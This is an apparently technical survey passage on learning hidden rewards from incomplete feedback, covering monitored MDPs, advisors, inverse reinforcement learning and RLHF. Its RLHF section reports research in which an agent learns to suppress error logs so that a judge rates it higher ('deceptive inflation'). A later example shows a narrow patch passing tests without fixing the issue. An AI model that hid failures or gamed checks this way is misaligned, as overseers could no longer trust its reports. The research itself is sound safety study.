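The learner still has to reach the places where rewards are visible. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start on the left and a large coin far away on the right. The learner can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which has a negative reward. As in partial monitoring, an optimistic learner never corrects its high estimates of the coins' value, so it always takes the nearer coin and never presses the button. The best policy is to take the large coin without pressing the button, but the learner can discover this only by pressing it.

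The method separates exploring from collecting reward. The learner counts how often it has taken each action in each state and makes the least-tried combination its target. After t steps, it heads for the target if log t divided by the target's count exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it follows the policy that currently looks best. It learns the quickest routes by predicting how soon and how often it will reach each target. The learner can always see whether it has reached a target, so its choice of where to explore isn't distorted by the rewards being hidden.

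If the learner can reach every target in at most D steps on average, the expected share of the first t steps that it spends exploring is below

(number of combinations) × D × (log t / threshold + 1) / t.

With 100 combinations, D = 20 and a threshold of 1, that is about 3% of the first million steps. The share tends to zero while every count keeps growing. The learner converges to an optimal policy under the three conditions above.

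Parisi and colleagues tested their method on small grids with monitors that hid rewards at random, penalized each observation, required a button press, relied on several experts with only one available at a time, or required a correct sequence of penalized actions. Across 100 runs, only their method found the optimal policy in the great majority of runs for every grid and monitor. Optimism did best when all rewards were visible and the environment was predictable, but it settled on inferior policies when the nonzero rewards were hidden half the time.

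This method treats all combinations alike, so it would also spend time on combinations that provide no information. The guarantee does not cover how fast the policy improves, and keeping a count for every combination is possible only in small environments.

### When some rewards are never visible

Now suppose the second condition fails and some rewards stay hidden whatever the learner does. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a learner choosing between three paths. One leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and the third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The learner can never see what the third path brings. They define the best policy as the one that would be optimal if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value, so the learner should take the gold.

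They call this policy minimax-optimal, but it maximizes the learner's worst-case reward rather than minimizing its worst-case regret. Suppose the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10. Always taking the gold has a regret of 0.9 if the treasure is there. A learner minimizing worst-case regret would gamble on the third path about 8% of the time, which lowers its worst-case regret to about 0.83 but risks meeting the snake.

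A pessimistic learner, which assumes the worst about everything it hasn't seen, will avoid rewards that it could have seen with more effort. The algorithm therefore switches between two kinds of episode. In one, the learner builds a model of the environment and the monitor and acts on it, with a bonus for whatever it knows poorly and the lowest possible value for any reward it has never seen. In the other, it tries only to reveal rewards it has never seen. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it assumes that the chance of success could still be as high as 1 − e^(−b/n), where b sets the degree of confidence. With b = 5, this upper limit is 39% after 10 attempts, 5% after 100 and 0.5% after 1,000. The learner can never prove that a reward is permanently hidden, so it must decide when to stop trying.

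With high probability, the algorithm's policy falls more than ε short of the worst-case optimum on at most about

(states × actions × longest episode) / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here ρ is the smallest chance of seeing a reward, leaving out those that are never visible. This is the first such bound for monitored processes. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler setting that the dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable. If a camera works only 5% of the time, learning can take about 20 times as long as with one that always works. The bound is no guide to actual training times, since at γ = 0.99 the factor (1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies it by ten billion.

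In practice the algorithm learned much faster. It did better than the method from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and about as well on the other five. On a grid where monitoring revealed rewards only 5% of the time, the learner needed about 30% fewer steps when it knew in advance how the monitor worked.

The same grid contained cells with permanently hidden rewards. The new method learned to avoid them and went to the treasure, while the older one kept visiting them because it never corrected its random initial guesses about their value. But the hidden rewards were all −10, the lowest value on the grid, so assuming the worst was correct. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the older method would eventually work if it started from pessimistic guesses. The experiment shows that the algorithm reliably acts on pessimistic assumptions, but not how much reward this loses when hidden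 rewards are mostly harmless.

### The unmonitored half of the room

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaces the table of average rewards with a neural network that predicts rewards from a description of the situation. The learner can then use feedback from one situation to estimate rewards in similar ones instead of assuming the worst, as a person who has watered plants under supervision does with the plants next door.

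In one experiment, a simulated robot waters eight plants in a room of 100 cells. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. The room has more than 10²¹ possible states, too many to store in a table. In one test, monitoring, which reveals the rewards, works only in the left half of the room. The robot's observations are consistent with watering being harmful on the right, so no single policy is best for every reward function that fits them, and the problem is formally unsolvable. The robot nevertheless watered plants properly in both halves. The network's average squared error was practically the same where rewards were hidden as where they were visible (a ratio of 1.004).

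They then put cacti, which water harms, in the right half only. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although they looked different. The ratio of errors rose to more than two billion. That figure exaggerates the damage, since mistaking −1 for +1 is a squared error of only 4. The ratio is so large because the error in the monitored half was almost zero, which also means that no check confined to that half would have revealed the problem.

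Both results come from the same method with the same kind of data. The method worked in the first room because the two halves followed the same rule, but the robot could not check that they did.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried to make the robot more careful with unfamiliar plants. They trained 500 reward models from different random starting points, expecting their predictions to differ for things absent from the training data. In a *k-of-N* policy, the learner repeatedly samples N of the models and improves its policy for the k that predict the worst results. Suppose that 80% of the models predict +1 for watering a strange plant and 20% predict −1. The average prediction is +0.6. Over many samples of ten models, the five lowest predictions average about +0.2, and the lowest averages about −0.8. If leaving the plant alone is worth 0, the learner still waters it under a 5-of-10 policy but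 not under a 1-of-10 policy.

In the test, the robot could observe both plants and cacti in the monitored half. The other half also contained new kinds of plant. Three digits describe each kind, with 1-1-0 for an ordinary plant and 0-1-1 for a cactus.

| Kind of plant in the unmonitored half | Waterings per episode with the original reward model | Change under 5-of-10 | Change under 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
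| Ordinary (1-1-0) | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| New (1-0-0) | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| New (1-1-1) | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| New (0-1-0) | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |

The robot never watered two further kinds of plant under any policy. It often watered the 1-0-0 plants, probably because their code is the exact opposite of a cactus's, though the average of 4.01 is very uncertain (95% interval 0.81 to 8.02). The cautious policies cut this watering to about a fifth without neglecting ordinary plants. Some of the improvement may come from using many models instead of one, since a good ensemble is often more accurate than a single network. The method also depends on the models disagreeing, because even the most cautious policy would have watered cacti if all 500 models had made the same mistake about them.

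### Mistakes that last

If a robot kills a plant while testing whether the plant likes water, it can't use what it learned to care for that plant. Kosoy's regret bound excludes such *traps* by requiring τ to be finite, and the convergence results for monitored processes require that the learner can reach every state from every other. With traps, no learner can guarantee low regret by experimenting alone. For example, if one of two identical doors leads to permanent ruin, a learner that opens one to find out which is safe may be ruined by doing so.

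The learner's own destruction is usually a trap, and it is also a problem for Kosoy's definition of reward. She considers a bodyguard robot that can stop a bullet only with its own body. Once destroyed, the robot observes nothing, whether or not the person survived. Both outcomes are therefore the same instrumental state and must have the same reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer the one in which the person survives. Treating the robot as a "ghost" that can still observe but not act is a possible fix, but Kosoy considers it too fragile to rely on.

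Kosoy's preferred solution is to give the learner an advisor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) studies a learner that can hand any decision to an advisor who knows the environment better. The advisor only has to always avoid actions that permanently lower the average reward still achievable, and to have at least some fixed probability of taking a nearly optimal action.

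The learner keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and how the advisor would act in it. Roughly, it takes an action on its own only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. This happens only when the hypotheses differ about the advisor's behaviour, so each of the advisor's choices tends to eliminate some of them, and the number of delegations grows only logarithmically with the number of hypotheses. The regret is of order T^(3/4), even if the environment contains traps.

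In this version the learner sees its own reward. Kosoy had earlier proved a bound of T^(2/3) for a setting where only the advisor sees the reward, but that advisor had to choose the best action more often than any other. She concedes that even this version's weaker requirement is unrealistic for people, because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe. The theory therefore wouldn't cover an AI system meant to prevent disasters that people can't prevent themselves.

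In the 2019 essay, Kosoy suggests combining the two ideas. While the learner is functioning, its reward would have to be testable by an experiment known to be safe. The reward after its destruction could be anything, and the learner would rely on the advisor's behaviour to judge when a sacrifice is worthwhile. By the same logic, if the advisor acted to shut the learner down, the learner would help. She expects that a regret bound can be proved for this combination but doesn't prove one.

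### Four responses to a reward nobody can check

The methods in this section give different results when the feedback can never determine the goal. An example is an unfamiliar plant in a room that the owner never enters.

| Response | What the robot does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude such rewards by definition | ignores the plant if its fate could never affect any observation | only testable things mattering |
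| Assume the worst | leaves the plant alone if doing nothing is known to be harmless | a realistic lower limit on the reward |
| Rely on a prior | waters it if it resembles plants that need water | the resemblance being a good guide |
| Defer to an advisor | does what the owner might do | the owner knowing which actions are safe |

Excluding untestable rewards does little harm when they concern something that makes no difference to anyone. But the exclusion can also remove things people care about a great deal, as the bodyguard example shows. Whether a reward is testable depends on the learner's own actions and observations, so a person's survival can be left out of the goal merely because the robot won't be there to see it.

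Assuming the worst is attractive when one option is known to be safe. In the plant example, though, leaving the plant alone may also kill it. If the worst case is equally bad for both options, assuming the worst gives no reason to prefer either. The robot's choices also depend on the lower limit set on reward. A designer who sets it at −1,000 as a precaution may get a robot that gives up large, certain rewards to avoid a small chance of entering an unmonitored room.

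Of the four approaches, only a prior let a learner do well in the half-monitored room, but a prior also led the robot to water the cacti. A k-of-N policy lies between a prior and pessimism, and k and N determine how close it is to each. A learner cannot work out the right k and N for the unmonitored half from any amount of experience in the monitored half.

Deferring to an advisor is the only response that adds evidence rather than making an assumption about the missing evidence, because an advisor can supply information that the environment never will. The learner must still assume something about how the advisor's choices relate to what is good. For example, if the owner waters every plant out of habit, a robot that defers to her will water the cactus too.

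## What can be learned from a person's choices and judgments?

A learner can treat people's choices, and the judgments they give when asked, as feedback on a hidden goal. This feedback can be imperfect. For example, an owner who waters every plant out of habit is an imperfect guide to what her plants need. As with any other feedback structure, the test is whether all the goals that would produce the same behaviour share a best action. Much of the theory assumes unlimited data, so any remaining ambiguity comes from the kind of data and not from chance.

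### What unlimited data leaves open

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. The learner needs a *behavioural model*, a rule that gives the behaviour each reward would lead to. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) works out how much ambiguity about the reward the common behavioural models leave, partly in joint work with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts. Three changes to a reward can leave the behaviour the same.

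- *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount.
- *Redistribution* changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps the action's expected reward the same.
- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

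| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy choices that favour better actions | potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons between whole courses of events | potential shaping with one value of Φ for all starting states, and any change to steps that can never occur |
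| Error-free preferences between lotteries over courses of events | the same as for noisy comparisons, plus positive scaling |

In the second row, the person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's long-term value). In the third, she prefers the first of two courses of events with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))), where G₁ and G₂ are their total rewards. The learner knows β, which measures how reliably she chooses. If the learner didn't know β, both rows would also list scaling, because doubling all rewards and halving β leaves every choice probability the same.

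Noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones because their frequencies show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. With β = 1, a person who chooses A over B 73% of the time values A about 1 more than B, and one who chooses it 95% of the time values it about 2.9 more. Someone who never errs would choose A every time in both cases. The noise helps only because serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. A person who acts at random a tenth of the time, whatever is at stake, reveals no more than a person who never errs.

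All four kinds of data are sufficient for choosing a policy in the same environment. The last three also determine how all policies rank, because two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by the three changes listed above. Optimal behaviour alone shows only what ranks first. A guest who always takes tea when offered tea, coffee or water might value them at 3, 2 and 1 or at 3, 1 and 2, and the host can learn which only by seeing what the guest chooses when there is no tea.

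### Two rewards that part ways

Noisy choices have a similar weakness when the environment changes. Suppose a courier can take the main road, which always has a reward of 0.6, or a shortcut, which gets her there early on 80% of days and late on 20%. Two reward functions explain her behaviour equally well.

| | Early | Late | Shortcut's average now | Shortcut's average if only 30% of trips are early |
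|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reward B | 0.75 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.925 |

Under reward B she slightly prefers the late days, perhaps because a delay gives her time for a coffee. Both rewards give the shortcut an average of 0.8, so she chooses it equally often under either, however noisy her choices are. Then roadworks make 70% of shortcut trips late. She should now switch to the main road under A but stay on the shortcut under B. An assistant that plans her route with B when A is true loses 0.3 in reward per trip.

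Asking her to compare an early trip with a late one would distinguish A from B. With β = 1, she prefers the early trip 73% of the time under A and 44% under B. But comparisons of past trips don't show what she would think of a bridge that isn't open yet, so the learner would also have to ask her about imaginary trips.

### Goals and mistakes

All these results assume the learner already knows the behavioural model. If the learner also has to infer how people err, many more goals are consistent with the same choices. For example, a user who always picks the brief version of an answer, and often has to come back with a follow-up question, may prefer brevity or may want a complete answer and misjudge which version provides it.

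| What the user wants | How the user chooses | What the assistant should give |
|---|---|---|
| short reads, even at the price of follow-ups | picks the best option | brief answers |
| few follow-ups | underestimates how much brief answers leave out | thorough answers |
| long reads | always picks the worst option | thorough answers |
| nothing in particular | picks by habit | either |

Each row fits all of the user's choices. Watching for longer cannot help the assistant decide between the first two, by the earlier argument about goals with identical feedback.

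Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this argument in general form in 2018. They split a person's behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into actions. Any behaviour fits a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what the person does. It also fits a planner that always chooses the action with the lowest reward, combined with the negative of that first reward.

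Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't rule out a perverse planner by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Adding two fixed instructions to that program, one to reward whatever it does and one to maximize reward, produces a pair that is longer only by a constant. This pair is almost as simple as any explanation can be, yet it treats every blunder as intended. A pair that separates the person's goal from her mistakes also has to encode how to tell them apart, which probably makes it longer. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner changes the length by only a few symbols, so simplicity barely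 distinguishes a goal from its opposite.

The constant depends on the programming language. If the language has short names for ordinary human wishes and errors, the sensible explanation might well be the shortest. But whoever designs that language has already built in the knowledge about people that a preference for simplicity was meant to replace.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes the same difficulty in his "easy goal inference problem". The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers the problem wide open. Better prediction doesn't solve it, because a perfect model of a person only lets an AI system imitate her. To do better than she does, the system needs a model of her errors, which determines which parts of her behaviour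 to discard.

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts they would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

Most algorithms assume an error model, usually some version of the noisy choices above. This rules out the perverse planner, but it also makes the learner mistake any systematic error for a preference. The learner can instead learn the error model from data, an approach that Skalse credits to Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019). This is possible if the learner can watch people pursue goals it already knows.

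For example, suppose a travel assistant asks a user to pick the cheaper of two flights, and he gets it right 90% of the time when the prices differ by €20. In the noisy-choice model, this gives β ≈ 0.11 per euro. When booking for himself, he chooses a direct flight over a connection that is €40 cheaper 80% of the time, so the assistant infers that he values the direct flight at about €53. If he is in fact twice as careful with his own money as he was in the exercise, the correct value is about €46, so this mistake in the error model changes the estimate only slightly. But suppose he overlooked a €30 baggage fee on the direct flight and thought it was only €10 more expensive. Then he values it at about €23 and would not want to pay €40 for it. His choices look the same whether or not he overlooked the fee, so observing more of them won't reveal the error.

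Skalse argues that no behavioural model will be entirely right, so it is important to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. The flight example shows that this depends on the kind of error. A wrong noise level changed the estimate by €7, while the full effect of an unmodelled oversight carried over into the estimate.

### Choosing between two drafts

The results on ambiguity ignore any loss incurred while collecting data, but an assistant that collects comparisons while it serves users has to count the loss from each one. Suppose it shows the user two drafts, and the user picks one without indicating how good either is. If the loss is the average of the two drafts' losses, showing one brief and one thorough draft gives a loss of 1/2 whichever kind the user wants, and the choice reveals which kind that is. This is the running example with a loss of c = 1/2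 for asking, which is an easy game.

The same reasoning covers any number of answers. Suppose each answer has a utility of 1 if it suits the user and 0 if it doesn't, and the learner sees only which of two answers wins, or that they draw. If a win for the first answer scores +1, a win for the second −1 and a draw 0, the score equals the first answer's utility minus the second's. This is a dueling bandit like the linear one described earlier, and it is locally observable for the same reason. In 2015, Pratik Gajane and Tanguy Urvoy placed this version, the utility-based dueling bandit, in the easy class.

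That classification holds only if the comparison itself adds no loss. If reading a second draft adds a loss of 0.05, the comparison becomes a question with c = 0.55 and the game is hard. By the earlier estimate, worst-case regret is then about 3,700 over a million requests.

Which draft wins also doesn't show whether either was any good. This matters only if the assistant can decline to answer, just as it mattered in the earlier example with the plain answer only if the assistant could add nothing.

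### Judges who see only part of what happened

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), human judges compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward to the judges' choices and train the AI system to maximize it. The ambiguity results assume that the judges see everything that affects the reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who see only part of this and fill in the rest with their beliefs.

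In their main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, for a reward of 1, and may now try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success is worth another 10 and failure −5. The judge reads only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. This hidden failure is worth −6 instead of −5. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and a judge who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure.

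| What the agent does next | True average reward | Average reward in the judge's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Ordinary RLHF maximizes the last column, so the agent learns to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. Moderate suspicion from the judge doesn't prevent this here, because hiding looks better than logging unless the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

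Strong suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed and the judge is 90% sure that silence hides a failure. The agent should stop, for a reward of 1, but the judge would estimate that reward at −4.4. A logged attempt is worth −2.5, which the judge estimates correctly, so the agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up reward to keep the judge from underestimating its performance. For logs that depend only on what happened, Lang and colleagues prove that one of the two problems must occur whenever no policy is both truly best and best-looking.

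Part of the trouble is that ordinary RLHF treats the judge as fully informed. Now suppose the learner knows exactly what the judge believes. Let G(h) be the total reward of a history h, and let B(h | o) be the probability the judge assigns to h after seeing the log o. Unlimited comparisons reveal the average Σₕ B(h | o) G(h) for every log, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues' theorem describes what remains open. Apart from the constant, the totals G + D fit the judge's choices as well as G does exactly when

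- Σₕ B(h | o) D(h) = 0 for every log o, and
- D is itself a sum of rewards for the states in each history.

The first condition means that the changes cancel in the judge's mind. The second excludes changes that no reward on states could produce.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Both kinds of success are actually worth 10. But if the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent suppressed errors, rewards of 9 for a success without suppression and 19 for a success with it also average 10, since 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 19 = 10. With these rewards and a 50% success rate, hiding errors is worth 7.5 on average and logging them is worth 3. A learner with a perfect model of the judge can therefore still conclude that it should hide its errors.

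In a second example, the learner can infer the objective even though one log is ambiguous. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for it. With the default settings, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that the agent stopped there or that it also installed NumPy. Every other log has only one explanation. The learner can infer the value of Python alone from the judge's verdicts on failed NumPy installations with and without Python. Suppose the judge is 90% sure that no message means success and rates the ambiguous log 4.5 higher than Python alone. NumPy must then add 4.5/0.9 = 5. The learner can calculate this because the same states appear in several histories and have the same reward in each. If each history could have any value, the judge's average over the two explanations wouldn't be enough to determine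 the value of each.

Lang and colleagues tried both examples with a simulated judge. In four test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that used the judge's true beliefs found it in three. They attribute the one failure to the remaining ambiguity and one of the successes to luck, because ambiguity remained there too. They gave this version the judge's exact beliefs, which no developer could do for a real person. But they prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

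### Modelling what the judge believes

People don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer system, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes outcomes by a few features that people care about. In each outcome, a feature has a true strength and a strength that the judge believes it has. The objective is a list of rewards, one per feature, and the judge's rating is the sum of each feature's believed strength times its reward.

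In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Jumps in time | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together imply that jumps in time are worth 2 and moral lessons −1. The other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to predict how Alice would rate any story, provided she cares only about these four features.

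Learning is harder when the judge overlooks a feature. Suppose a reviewer rates several programs and misses a security hole in one of them. If he notices no holes in the others, his ratings don't depend on how much he minds holes, so even a reward that favours them fits his ratings perfectly. Adding one program with a hole he does notice removes the ambiguity. For example, if he gives valid code a 5 and the same code with a visible hole a −3, a hole is worth −8. The learner can then correct his rating of the program with the unnoticed hole from 5 to −3, provided it can detect the hole and knows that he missed it.

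Lang and Forré's general condition resembles the test for global observability. The learner can recover the value of every outcome if the true features of each outcome are a weighted sum of the features the judge believes he sees in the outcomes he rates. As before, a weaker condition is often enough to make a decision.

The learner can also work without knowing the judge's list of features, by using a larger model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings the true model allows. If the larger model leaves no ambiguity, it gives the right values. But a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so a designer who adds features to be safe may need ratings of a wider range of outcomes. Lang and Forré propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave the experiments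 to future work.

### Several imperfect judges

Developers often pool the votes of many people and automated graders. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this helps when every source is somewhat wrong. In each of K rounds, M judges compare the learner's result with one from a fixed reference policy. Each judge's probability of preferring the learner's result may differ from an ideal judge's, but for each judge these differences add up to at most ω over the K rounds. Regret is how many more comparisons the best policy would be expected to win than the learner if the ideal judge decided them.

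Shi and colleagues prove that, whatever the algorithm, the regret in the worst case is at least of order

max(√(K/M), ω),

up to logarithmic factors and the limit of K. The first term is due to chance, and more judges reduce it. To show that the second is unavoidable, they construct two instances with two actions each. In the first instance, the ideal judge prefers action 1 to the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ and action 2 with probability 1/2. In the second instance, the actions trade places. The real judges always toss a fair coin. They are wrong by Δ whenever the learner takes the better action and exactly right otherwise, so with Δ = ω/K their total error never exceeds ω. (If ω is above K/4, Δ is 1/4 instead.) The votes look the same in both instances. Averaged over the two, the learner takes the worse action half the time, for a regret of ΔK/2 = ω/2.

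Suppose there are a million rounds and ω = 100, so each judge is off by one hundredth of a percentage point on average. Leaving out constants, the first term is 1,000 for one judge, 100 for a hundred judges and 10 for ten thousand. The second term stays at 100, so adding judges beyond about a hundred hardly helps.

Shi and colleagues also give an algorithm for a learner that knows how its actions affect the environment. The algorithm's regret is of order √(K/M) + ω, apart from a factor for the number of features. It gives less weight to comparisons about which the learner is still very uncertain, so a few misleading votes can't distort its estimates too much. They argue that a common optimistic method that gives all votes equal weight can have a regret of order ω√K, or 100,000 in this example. Their proof takes the crucial step from earlier work on bandits with corrupted rewards. If the learner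 must also discover how its actions affect the environment, extra judges don't help it do so faster, because they all judge the same course of events.

The bound treats every disagreement with the ideal judge as an error, so it doesn't apply where people want different things. It is also useful only if the judges' errors become rarer or smaller over time. A judge who is off by one percentage point in every round has ω = K/100, and the average regret may then not shrink at all. Judges who all read the same incomplete log can make this kind of error. Pooling their votes removes the noise but not the mistake they share, so one judge who saw the suppressed error messages could be more useful than a thousand who didn't.

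## What follows for AI systems that infer users' goals after release?

Developers already train AI systems on users' ratings, edits and follow-up messages, none of which is the latent reward. The observability test applies here too, so data from more users won't separate goals that produce the same signals. Nobody can write out the full matrices for a chatbot, but a designer can apply the test to a few goals that seem easy to confuse.

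### A coding agent with two possible goals

The following game is an illustration, and its losses are invented. A user asks a coding agent to fix an issue in which a program crashes on dates before 1970 and two tests fail. The agent can write a narrow patch that handles only the dates in those tests, or a full repair that handles every date before 1970 but changes more code, which the user has to read. Both make all the tests pass. Some users want the whole issue fixed, while others only want the tests to pass, perhaps because they will replace the program next week.

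| Action | Loss if the goal is passing tests | Loss if the goal is fixing the issue | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow patch | 0 | 1 | all tests pass |
| Full repair | 0.2 | 0 | all tests pass |
| Full repair and 100 further tests | 0.22 | 0.02 | all tests pass |
| Ask which the user wants, then do it | 0.05 | 0.05 | the goal |
| Send the narrow patch to a human reviewer, and repair fully if rejected | 0.1 | 0.3 | "accept" or "reject" |

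Test results depend on the code, not on what the user wants, so each of the first three actions contributes only the row (1, 1) to the signal matrices. The narrow patch's losses minus the full repair's are (−0.2, 1), which is not a multiple of that row. Further tests of the narrow patch would show only that it still crashes on other dates, which the agent already knew, and not whether the user minds. A question or a review adds the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the loss difference is −0.2 times the first row plus the second.

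If the agent can neither ask nor get a review, the game is hopeless. The best it can guarantee is a regret of 1/6 per task under either goal, or about 167 over a thousand tasks, by choosing the narrow patch on one task in six. With a single user whose goal never changes, asking one question reduces the total regret to 0.05. If goals vary from task to task, the game is easy when the loss from asking a question is at most 1/6, the average loss at which the patch and the repair tie, and hard when it is higher.

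The agent doesn't always need to know the goal. If the full repair changed no more code than the patch, it would have a loss of 0 in both columns and be the best action for every user. A developer who makes thorough repairs easier to check may therefore gain as much as one who adds a question.

### A loss that more tests cannot remove

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, study a coding model that writes a program and tests for it, runs them, reads the report and tries again. They split the reward into two parts. The first, which the model can observe, is how well the program passes the model's tests. The second is a hidden correction for whether those tests match what the user meant, and the model learns about it only from the task description.

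They treat the repeated attempts as approximate Thompson sampling and prove that, over T attempts,

expected regret ≤ β√(TΓ) + TΔ.

Γ measures the total uncertainty about test results, and β depends on the number of possible programs and tests. If Γ stays bounded, the first term shrinks relative to T as the model learns how the software libraries behave, but the second term doesn't. Δ is the average reward the model would still lose even if it knew the result of every test it could run, because the description fits more than one program.

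Menet and colleagues estimated Δ by comparing Qwen3-235B when it was given the results of the benchmark's own scoring tests with the same model when it was given only the results of tests it had written. The model made ten attempts per task.

| Benchmark | Solved with scoring tests | Solved with its own tests | Estimated Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard (148 tasks using many libraries) | 63.8% | 33.1% | 30.7 points |
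| QiskitHumanEvalSim (143 quantum programming tasks) | 72.3% | 56.2% | 16.1 points |
| LeetCodeDataset (228 puzzles) | 72.1% | about the same | about 0 |

The LeetCode descriptions usually include examples of inputs and correct outputs, which leave little room for misreading. When Menet and colleagues added such examples and a summary of the scoring tests to the quantum programming tasks, the gain from repeated attempts rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents resolve real issues in software projects, the estimated Δ for another model was only 5.3 points. Issue reports apparently contain many clues about what the people who wrote them want.

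The estimate combines the effects of ambiguity and poor test writing. With the same descriptions, two other models improved greatly when they saw the scoring tests but hardly at all when they used their own tests. The comparison also counts any program that passes the scoring tests as correct, so it cannot detect a narrow patch that passes them without resolving the issue.

Part of Δ is avoidable. Suppose a description fits two programs, and the model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. Thompson sampling picks each program with those probabilities, so it matches the user's meaning with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and Δ is 0.42. Always choosing the likelier program would fail only 30% of the time. Asking the user which program they meant would eliminate those remaining failures, which no amount of testing can do.

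Menet and colleagues suggest deciding when to ask by comparing the model's last few programs and measuring how often two of them behave differently. This gave estimates of 27.1 points for BigCodeBenchHard and 11.7 for the quantum tasks, somewhat below the estimates in the table. The method depends on differences between the programs, so it would miss a description that the model misreads in the same way every time.

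### What users reveal in conversation

Users give plenty of feedback in conversations, but little of it is praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of users' messages opened a conversation, 40% were new requests, and another 27% were renewed attempts at a request, with feedback on the previous answer. Only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% were renewed attempts with feedback.

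Complaints are far more common than praise, and a designer has to guess what it means when a user doesn't complain. A user who changes topic may be satisfied or may have given up. The category of new requests also includes messages that substantially reformulate an earlier request, so it probably hides some dissatisfaction.

Even recognising feedback is difficult. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, another collection of real chats. A language model with an improved prompt found only about 36% of the feedback, and about 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Praise was a doubtful guide to quality, because some of it was for answers that a model should have refused to give. The requests that preceded praise were also slightly more toxic than average.

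Indirect measures can be weaker still. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), users' ratings had a correlation of −0.18 with response time, which accounts for about 3% of the variation, and 0.07 with message length. The same study used past conversations to estimate what would happen if the coach always used its software tools. This policy had the best combined score of the four tested, so a designer who looked only at the average would have chosen it for everyone. But compared with never using tools, it raised estimated satisfaction for only one of three types of user and lowered it for the other two.

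### What improved after training

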